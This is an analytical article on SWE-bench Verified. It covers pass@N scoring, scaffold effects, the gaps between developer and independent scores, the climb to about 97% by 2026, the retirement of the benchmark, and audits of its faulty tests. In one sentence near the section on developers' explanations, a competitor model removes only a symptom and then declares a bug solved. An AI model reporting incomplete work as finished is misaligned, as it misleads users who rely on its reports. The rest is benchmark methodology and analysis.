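chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

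If the model solves a task one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. On average, though, only two of the ten patches are correct, and a program that must submit one patch has to pick a correct one. A score that counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds does not test that choice.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as they increased the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude, so a pass@N score means little without the value of N.

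On Lite, Agentless solved 126 tasks at pass@40 but 96 with selection. Anthropic's 80.2% is also a score with selection, because the model submitted one patch per task, chosen without information from the hidden tests.

A programmer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests, so nobody could get a pass@N result in practice. Selection could work in practice, but Anthropic did not offer it to customers when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) criticizes the Claude 4 scores for the same reason and calls their presentation arguably misleading, though it accepts that customers would benefit from the method if they could use it. It recommends comparing models as customers will use them. Comparing scores at equal computing cost would also be fair, but developers don't publish the figures needed to do this.

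### A scaffold that does not suit the model

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran many models in two scaffolds on *Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 Verified tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 24% in a general-purpose agent that Princeton also uses for other benchmarks, according to *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)*. The sample is small, but a gap of 15 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

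Some models score 0% in one setting but not in another. On the full *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 has one score of 46%, or 23 of the 50 bugs, and another of 0%. Since o3 could fix those 23 bugs in one setting, something about the other setting probably kept it from delivering a usable patch.

The runs also differed in how much work the models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run in SWE-agent cost $389, while the other run cost $73, so part of the 30-point gap between them may reflect longer runs rather than better tools.

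### mini-SWE-agent

To compare models fairly, several organisations now run all of them in the same very simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. It comes from the same Princeton and Stanford team as SWE-bench and SWE-agent.

*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a core loop of about 100 lines of code. The model writes one shell command at a time. After each command, the program adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

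The scaffold has no file viewer, search command or edit command. To change a line, the model has to use standard Linux tools or write a small script. Each command runs separately, so if the model moves to another folder, the next command starts from the original one.

In 2024 SWE-agent's designers wrote special commands so that GPT-4 Turbo would not have to work under these conditions. The same team explains on the program's download page, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, that newer models no longer need much of this help, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% in the simple loop.

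Keeping the full conversation has a price, because the model has to process it again at every step. If each step adds *t* tokens, then *n* steps require

total tokens = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

An agent resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so 45 steps that add 1,000 tokens each use about a million tokens in total, although the final conversation contains only 45,000. Claude Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per task in one set of tests with mini-SWE-agent. Most of these were repeats, which model providers usually discount, and the average task cost $1.05.

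### Three boards that hold the scaffold fixed

| Board | Tasks | Tools | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, "bash only" | 500 | Shell | One configuration for every model |
| Vals AI | 500 | Shell | Each provider's default settings, with the highest token limit |
| Epoch AI | 484 | Shell and two editing tools | At most 2 million new tokens and 20 million repeated ones |

The main SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make many attempts and review them. The creators therefore added a "bash only" board, named after a common Linux shell, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. They state on the SWE-bench website that they do not tune the setup to raise scores.

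The setup of mini-SWE-agent changed between versions 1 and 2. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 uses the tool-calling system that providers build into their models. Version 1 also set the models' randomness to zero where possible, and version 2 doesn't adjust it. The creators warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, also uses mini-SWE-agent. It accepts that a better scaffold may exist for any given model, but wants the score to depend on the model as much as possible. Its scores are fairly close to those on the SWE-bench team's bash-only board. GPT-5 mini scored 60.8% on Vals AI's board and 59.9% on the bash-only board, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 74%, respectively.

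Epoch AI uses a similar loop but adds two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Other developers often adopt these formats, so most models have probably been exposed to at least one. After each step, the program shows the model how many tokens it has left. The containers have no internet access, and Epoch AI removes the later history of each repository, as Cognition did for Devin.

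On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold, rebuilt the test environments and changed the token limits. It then retested the most important models and found that their performance improved "significantly". It gave no average gain, but earlier scores suggest how large the gain could have been. Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible* (2025) put the best score on Epoch AI's board at 65% in November 2025, for a Claude model. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the leading model scored roughly 10 points or more below its developer's figure under the old setup.

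Epoch AI's standard chart now includes only results from the new version. Combining them with the old results would show a jump in February 2026 caused by changes to the scaffold, environments and token limits rather than the models.

### Developers' figures and Vals AI's

Developers mostly report higher scores than Vals AI does. Several of the published figures in the table below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety that also lists competitors' scores. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come from a comparison that Kaviani reproduces in *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*.

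| Model | Published figure | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 54.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 60.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 76.4% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
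| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Both sides test nearly the same tasks, so the choice of tasks adds little to the gap, leaving only the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs of Devstral 2. If other models vary about as much, chance would rarely produce a gap of 4 points or more. Nine of the ten differences also go in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance.

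OpenAI's score for GPT-5 is 5.9 points higher than Vals AI's, probably for several reasons. OpenAI ran the model at high reasoning effort, while Vals AI uses default settings, which for GPT-5 means medium effort. OpenAI also instructed the model to verify its solutions thoroughly. Finally, OpenAI left out 23 tasks, which can explain at most 3.4 points of the difference.

Those causes can mostly be ruled out for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested it on all 500 tasks at the default effort and averaged five runs. Extended thinking made almost no difference, with scores of 80.6% with it and 80.9% without. That leaves the tools and the prompt as the most likely causes. Anthropic had long given its models an editing tool for these tests, and a model trained with one may make more mistakes when it has to edit files through the shell.

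Some models can score much lower with the plain loop. Vals AI measured 33.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although OpenAI had reported 60.7% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b in its own setup. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at fixing bugs, so the 33.6% probably reflects how well the model works with this loop, or with its default settings, more than its programming ability.

A developer's figure is closer to what a model can do in conditions that suit it. Vals AI's figure is better for comparing models from different companies, although it favours those that are good at using a shell.

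### Elaborate scaffolds lose their advantage

In 2024, CodeR solved more than twice as many SWE-bench Lite tasks as a plain shell agent with the same model. By 2026, the plain shell agent was ahead of commercial coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and one from the company Factory) in the few direct comparisons that Vals AI published.

| Model | Scaffold | Resolve rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
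|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |

GPT-5.5 solved 31 more tasks in the plain loop than in Codex, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. Opus 4.8's two results differed by 14 tasks, which could also happen between two runs of the same system.

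The commercial products may score lower because they stop sooner. Programmers often prefer an answer in two minutes to a slightly better one in nine, and Codex and Claude Code also cost half as much or less per task. However, Factory took almost as long as the plain loop and still scored about the same as Codex. GPT-5.5 also solved half of the tasks rated at one to four hours in both scaffolds and lost 6 to 7 points in Codex on the shorter ones, whereas stopping early might be expected to hurt the long tasks more. This is weak evidence, because the long group has only 42 tasks.

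The comparison with 2024 is also uneven because Chen and colleagues developed CodeR for this kind of task, while the commercial agents have to handle whatever customers ask. A scaffold built only for Verified might still beat the plain loop. But models can now do much of what CodeR's plans and SWE-agent's commands once did for them, so a general-purpose product can add little on bugs of this size.

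### Drawing a fair trend line

Mixing scores from different sources can make progress look much faster or slower than it was. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Opus 4.5 scored 6.0 points higher than GPT-5 in the developers' figures (80.9% against 74.9%) and 7.4 points higher in Vals AI's (76.4% against 69.0%). A chart that took GPT-5's score from Vals AI and Opus 4.5's from Anthropic would show a rise of 11.9 points. A chart that took GPT-5's score from OpenAI and Opus 4.5's from Vals AI would show a rise of 1.5 points.

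Scores with selection can also distort a chart. Sonnet 4's 80.2% with selection, from May 2025, is almost equal to Opus 4.5's 80.9% from November, so a line through both is nearly flat. On single attempts, the score rose by 8.2 points between the two models.

Even two consistent lines can have different slopes. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the published score rose by 16.8 points and Vals AI's by 24.4. Google's newer models are apparently better at working with a bare shell as well as at fixing bugs, and both skills raise scores in the plain loop. The developers' figures depend less on shell skill, but they also reflect every improvement the developers made to their tools and prompts.

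A fair trend line connects only single-attempt scores on the same tasks, from the same version of one scaffold, with the same rule for setting reasoning effort. If any of these changes, a new line should begin, ideally with a few models tested under both setups so that readers can measure how much the change affected scores.

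## From 81 to 97 percent, November 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified in November 2025, and that was still the record when OpenAI reviewed the benchmark three months later. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for a new model. By September, ten models from six developers had reached 92% or more in Vals AI's plain shell loop, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark.

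The table gives the developers' own single-attempt scores.

| Date | Model | Developer | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.2% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 80.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 80.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 93.9% |
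| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 87.6% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 96.0% |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which also list competitors' scores. Van Weelie's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) reports the 87.6% for Opus 4.7, and jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8* copies the same number from Anthropic's next card. OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores in February 2026, so its later models are missing. Kaliaperumal lists 85.1% as OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5, a model from April, but Anthropic's tables have no Verified score for it, and the origin of the number is uncertain.

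### A pause near 80 percent

Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 0.3 points of each other, a gap of less than two tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. If nearly a fifth of the tasks were impossible, models from different companies would level off at about the same score, as these three had.

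Progress also slowed in Vals AI's loop. The best score there rose from 76.4% for the November models to 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, a gain of 12 tasks.

Results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, suggest that broken tasks in Verified were not the whole cause. Anthropic reported 52.0% on Pro for Opus 4.5 and later 53.4% for Opus 4.6, so scores barely rose there either, despite far more room to improve. However, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran both models in the same scaffold, it measured a larger gain, from 51.4% to 56.7% (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

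Models can also become more efficient while the record score stays flat. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model, at medium effort, matched the best Verified score of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 while using 76% fewer output tokens.

### The jump in April

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, averaged over five runs. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had failed 96 of the 500 tasks, while Mythos Preview failed about 30. It was therefore possible to pass the tests for most of the tasks that earlier models had failed.

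A LessWrong commenter, writing under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, had expected scores to level off well below 100% and called the result a "huge discontinuous jump". The commenter converted the scores into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and got an increase from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The 34.4-hour figure is unreliable because, by the annotators' estimates, only three tasks in Verified take more than four hours. The commenter also conceded that the method could give almost any answer if nobody knew where scores would level off.

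Mythos Preview also improved on related benchmarks, so a trick specific to Verified probably does not explain the whole gain. The share of unsolved tasks fell by 68% on Verified, 52% on SWE-bench Pro and 43% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The larger drop on Verified could mean that its tasks are easier, or that models had more exposure to its projects in training. Anthropic screened the patches for memorised solutions and concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

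Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7, available to customers from 16 April, scored 6.3 points lower than Mythos Preview. It scored lower still in outside tests, with 82.0% in Vals AI's loop and 83% at Epoch AI.

The public got a model at the level of Mythos Preview about two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the two models share the same weights. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards and passes requests on sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so the safeguards made little difference to ordinary bug fixing.

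Opus 5 followed in July with 96.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had scored a point lower on Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored higher, with 80% to Opus 5's 79.2%. A one-point difference on Verified was no longer strong evidence that one model was better than another.

Near the top of the scale, percentage points make progress look slower than it is. Going from 90% to 95% adds only five points but halves the failures. Kaliaperumal therefore measures the trend in odds:

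odds = tasks solved ÷ tasks not solved

In a curve fitted to 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026, the odds of solving a task rise about 5.8-fold per year. The fit is rough because it mixes developers' scores with independent ones. By Anthropic's figures, the odds rose from 4.2 for Opus 4.6 in February to 24 for Opus 5 in July, about a year's growth at that rate in less than six months.

### Vals AI's final board

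Vals AI published its last update on 1 September 2026. These were the ten highest scores, all from the mini-SWE-agent loop:

| Model | Developer | Resolve rate | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.0% | 485 | $1.29 | 9 min 37 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 96.4% | 482 | $0.10 | 4 min 0 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 96.2% | 481 | $1.15 | 3 min 2 s |
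| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 95.6% | 478 | $0.78 | 10 min 4 s |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 95.4% | 477 | $0.40 | 3 min 0 s |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 95.4% | 477 | $0.34 | 14 min 1 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0% | 475 | $2.05 | 5 min 56 s |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 93.4% | 467 | $0.76 | 10 min 19 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 93.0% | 465 | $0.04 | 3 min 21 s |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 92.0% | 460 | $0.02 | 1 h 4 min |

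The top three are too close to rank. DeepSeek's model solved all 42 of the tasks rated at one to four hours, while Opus 5 solved 38, so DeepSeek's model solved at least four tasks that Opus 5 missed. Opus 5 still solved three more tasks overall, so it must have solved at least seven that DeepSeek's model missed. If the two models were equally good and each of those 11 tasks was a coin toss, a split of 7 to 4 or wider would happen more than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one task fewer than DeepSeek's model and is no easier to separate from the other two.

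Some new models still scored below 81%. Google's best entry, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 80.8%, and Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.6%.

The gap between Anthropic's figures and Vals AI's also closed. The two had differed by 5.6 points for Opus 4.7, but both were 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Fable 5. For Opus 5, Vals AI's score was a point higher than Anthropic's, a difference of five tasks, which could easily occur between two runs of the same model. The newer Claude models apparently no longer need Anthropic's own tools and settings to do well on bugs of this size.

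### Which tasks produced the gain

Opus 4.5 solved 382 tasks in the same loop, 103 fewer than Opus 5. Vals AI also breaks down each score by the annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take. The counts below are calculated from the totals and Vals AI's rounded percentages, and they are exact except for the first two for Opus 5, which could each be off by one.

| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 5 | Gain in tasks |
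|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 170 (88%) | 190 (98%) | 20 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 195 (75%) | 254 (97%) | 59 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 17 (40%) | 38 (90%) | 21 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0 (0%) | 3 (100%) | 3 |

About 57% of the gain came from tasks rated as taking 15 minutes to an hour, mostly because that group is large and contained 66 of Opus 4.5's 118 failures. Opus 5 eliminated 83% to 89% of the failures in each of the three larger groups, so by that measure it improved about equally on easy and hard tasks.

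Scores on the longer tasks improved earlier, though. Opus 4.7 solved 19 more tasks than Opus 4.6, and ten of these came from the 45 tasks rated above an hour, which make up 9% of the benchmark. Scores on the shortest tasks stayed at about 90%. The solve rate on tasks rated at one to four hours rose from 43% to 64%, a much larger gain than the modest rise in the overall score.

### Open-weight models and cost

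In the summer of 2025, the best commercial models were about 30 points ahead of DeepSWE, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. A year later, the best open-weight models had nearly caught up. According to Kaliaperumal, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It scored 93.4% in Vals AI's loop, eight tasks behind Fable 5, whose system card was published five weeks earlier. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to score above 93%.

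DeepSeek's model may have narrowed the gap further. Vals AI's board doesn't mark which models have open weights, but DeepSeek has usually published its weights. The name V4 Pro 0813 suggests a version from 13 August. If that is right and DeepSeek published this model's weights too, an open-weight model was within three tasks of the leader less than a month after Opus 5 came out. The text beside the board still describes a clear trend of closed models doing better, but that trend is hard to see among the top entries.

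Small models improved as well. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters judging by its name, scored 86.0%. DeepSWE, a slightly larger model, had reached 42.2% in 2025 with a different scaffold.

Costs varied far more than scores. At the listed averages, running all 500 tasks would cost about $645 with Opus 5 and $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. The best results were not especially cheap in 2024 either. A task solved by SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo cost $1.59 on average, a little more than Opus 5's average of $1.29 per task.

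The price of a given score, however, fell sharply. Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. By September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 88.8% at about one cent per task.

The lowest of these costs deserve some caution because they depend heavily on the discount for repeated text. Kaliaperumal gives GPT-5.6 Luna's standard price as $1 per million input tokens. The model used about 781,000 tokens per task, which would cost at least 78 cents without a discount and about 8 cents with a 90% discount on every token. Vals AI lists 4 cents, so the discount was larger, the price had fallen, or the figure is too low. The listed cost for Opus 5 is consistent with its prices and an ordinary discount.

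Low-priced models can be slow. GLM 5.3 Flash cost two cents per task but took over an hour, while GPT-5.6 Luna took less than four minutes.

### The developers' explanations

Anthropic attributes the gains mostly to models checking their work better. Axios reported that Opus 4.7 had a new ability to double-check its work, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes that model as much better at verifying its work and trying again until it succeeds. In one of its examples, Opus 5 worked on a real bug in an open-source package manager. It traced the bug to its source and also handled an unusual case that the community's own fix did not cover. Another company's model removed just the symptom, then declared the problem solved.

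This kind of checking should help on Verified, where an almost correct patch scores zero. But the bug fix is an example chosen for a product announcement, and it does not show how much of the rise came from checking.

Longer runs alone do not explain the higher scores. In Vals AI's loop, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 512,000 tokens per task, 11% fewer than GPT-5, and scored 96.2% compared with GPT-5's 69.0%. Opus 5 used 5% more tokens than Opus 4.5 and solved 103 more tasks. These totals are mostly repeated text, so they measure work only roughly, but they suggest that the newer models solved more tasks with a similar amount of work.

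Different effort settings also cannot explain most of the gain. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 without extended thinking and Opus 5 with thinking at maximum effort, so its figures do not compare the models under equal conditions. But Vals AI, using its default settings, measured a gain of 20.6 points, larger than Anthropic's 15.1.

The remaining explanation is training, but the companies disclose little about it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 mentions public and private data, text generated by other models, and further training after that, but gives no details about coding. Kaliaperumal reports that Moonshot AI changed Kimi K3's architecture to get 2.5 times as much out of its training resources, and openly aimed the training at benchmarks for agents. The same review says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work in a terminal, which is what the plain loop requires. Such training probably explains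 much of the climb, but neither the system card nor the review includes an experiment that isolates its effect on Verified.

### How the benchmark was retired

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing faulty tests and memorised fixes, and asked other developers to do the same. The highest score reported by a developer rose another 15 percentage points over the next five months.

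OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Its tasks require larger changes across several files, and OpenAI found less evidence that models had memorised the solutions. Models that Verified can no longer separate can also score very differently on Pro. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished four tasks apart on Vals AI's Verified leaderboard, but their developers reported Pro scores of 79.2% and 64.6%.

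Other organisations followed gradually. CAIS switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro because scores on Verified were approaching their maximum. Epoch AI has apparently not run the strongest newer models on Verified. Its highest score on the benchmark is still Opus 4.7's 83%, although 29 models now rank above Opus 4.7 on its overall index.

Anthropic kept reporting Verified for longer but gave it less prominence. In June 2026, the company included Verified in the summary table of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same card, Anthropic described GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as saturated at 94.1% and announced a plan to drop it, but announced no such plan for Verified at 95.5%. In July, Anthropic left Verified out of the summary table in the Opus 5 card and reported the 96.0% score only in a later section. The text of the launch announcement did not mention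 the benchmark.

Vals AI marked Verified as archived on its final leaderboard in September. It said that performance had saturated and that it would stop testing new models but keep the old results online. It is unclear whether developers have published Verified scores for models released since then.

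## Faulty tests and the highest attainable score

Faulty tests were one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping Verified in February 2026. Its reviewers had found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, mostly tests that reject working fixes. If those 82 tasks were impossible to solve, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, so it must have solved most of the 82.

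### Narrow and wide tests

Many of the faulty tests depend on details missing from the issue, such as the exact warning the scikit-learn test requires. OpenAI calls such a test narrow if it requires a particular implementation, and wide if it checks for something the issue does not describe.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type a value should have in Python code. For an argument declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to include "a : String". The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch puts the same logic in a function with a different name, Python raises an import error while loading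 the test file, and none of its tests can run.

The example of a wide test comes from the task sympy-18199. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and its description says that the function now also supports non-prime values of *p*. The task includes only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

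### The 2026 audit

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as in 2024, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
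| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI wrote in its summary that the tests in these tasks reject correct solutions. It later wrote that the faults make the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" for even the best model or person. This second claim is much stronger, since a test that rejects half of all correct solutions still accepts the other half. The way OpenAI selected the tasks does not show that they are this hard either, because o3 may have solved some of the 82 faulty tasks in many of its runs, and OpenAI did not report how often it did.

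The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it cannot be extended to the whole benchmark, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts the result to 16.4% of the 500 tasks. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362, some of which may have unfair tests that o3 happened to pass.

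### Other counts of faulty tasks

In June 2025 Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower error rate, between 5% and 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 30 invalid tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

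OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, nearly three times Brand and Denain's 30. About half of the difference comes from examining more hard tasks (138 instead of 85), and the rest from finding faults in a larger share of them (59% instead of 35%). The gap between those shares is unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably not due to leniency by Brand and Denain either, because they judged strictly to get an upper bound. For example, they rejected one task because its tests also covered negative minutes, while its issue described only a failure with negative hours.

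The number of reviewers may matter more. OpenAI had six engineers review every task, which gave it more chances to notice a fault. Its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that the number of tasks judged broken depends on who reviews them. Human engineers judged 249 of the 731 Pro tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken.

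Two studies covered all 500 Verified tasks. One of them, *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), compared each issue with its pull request and found mismatches in 68 tasks. Some mismatches do not make a task unfair, such as when a pull request completes an earlier fix. But the method probably misses many narrow tests, since it recorded only one task whose test requires exact wording that is absent from the issue. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the SWE-Gym training tasks and found tests that reject a valid fix in 82% of the tasks marked by PAIChecker's annotators and in 37% of the others.

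Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave each issue and its tests to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks. To check the method, the researchers also used it on 206 tasks that earlier reviews and agent results had identified as fair or unfair. It flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. These error rates allow a correction:

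true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The result is about 22.5%, or 113 tasks, so the errors nearly cancel. But the 206 tasks were clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones. The two models also could not see the repository, where existing code might clarify a detail that the issue leaves unclear.

| Study | Tasks examined | Faulty tasks found | Share of all 500 |
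|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of 85 unsolved tasks | 14 | 5% to 10% (estimate) |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 117 | 23.4% |

None of these figures is a count of impossible tasks. Aggarwal and Hu, for instance, flag a task if its tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most programmers would choose one that passes.

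A more direct check is whether any system has ever solved a given task. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. Partly for that reason, it doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores near 80%. Wang and colleagues looked at 131 systems on the official leaderboard and found only 34 tasks that none had solved. Even if all 34 were among OpenAI's 82, each of the other 48 had been solved by at least one system.

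When 131 systems attempt the same task, one can pass a faulty test by luck. If each has a 2% chance of choosing the function name that the test expects, there is a 93% chance that at least one will choose it.

### The ceiling and the scores above it

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and all the others solvable, the highest attainable score would be

100 × (500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The record at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was below this ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, well above it. A Hacker News reader noted that the new score conflicted with OpenAI's findings and asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or Anthropic had obtained the score improperly.

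A score above the ceiling gives the minimum number of faulty tasks a model must have solved. A model that fails 15 tasks in total must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. The table applies this reasoning to the plain-loop results from Vals AI. The last column does the same for the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged.

| Model | Tasks failed | Solved of OpenAI's 82 | Solved of the 117 flagged |
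|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 118 | 0 or more | 0 or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | 0 or more | at least 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | at least 25 | at least 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | at least 49 | at least 84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | at least 67 | at least 102 |

Lucky guesses cannot explain Opus 5's result. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the 82 tasks, it would solve 41 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a result of 67 would be nearly six standard deviations above the mean. Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5%, which Anthropic averaged over five runs, means that it also solved at least 59 of the 82 on average.

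Aggarwal and Hu flagged 26 of the 45 tasks rated as taking more than an hour. The top 30 public submissions, mostly from 2025, solved an average of only 16% of the flagged tasks. In Vals AI's test, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 long tasks, including the 26 flagged ones.

The faulty tests probably held scores down during the pause near 80%, even though they set no fixed limit. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, all from the top 30 submissions. Of these patches, 61% passed the looser tests. Counting them as successes would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission and raise the best score from 79.2% to 87.8%.

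These gains are an upper limit, because a wrong patch can also pass a looser test. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a case closely related to the reported bug.

### How models could pass unfair tests

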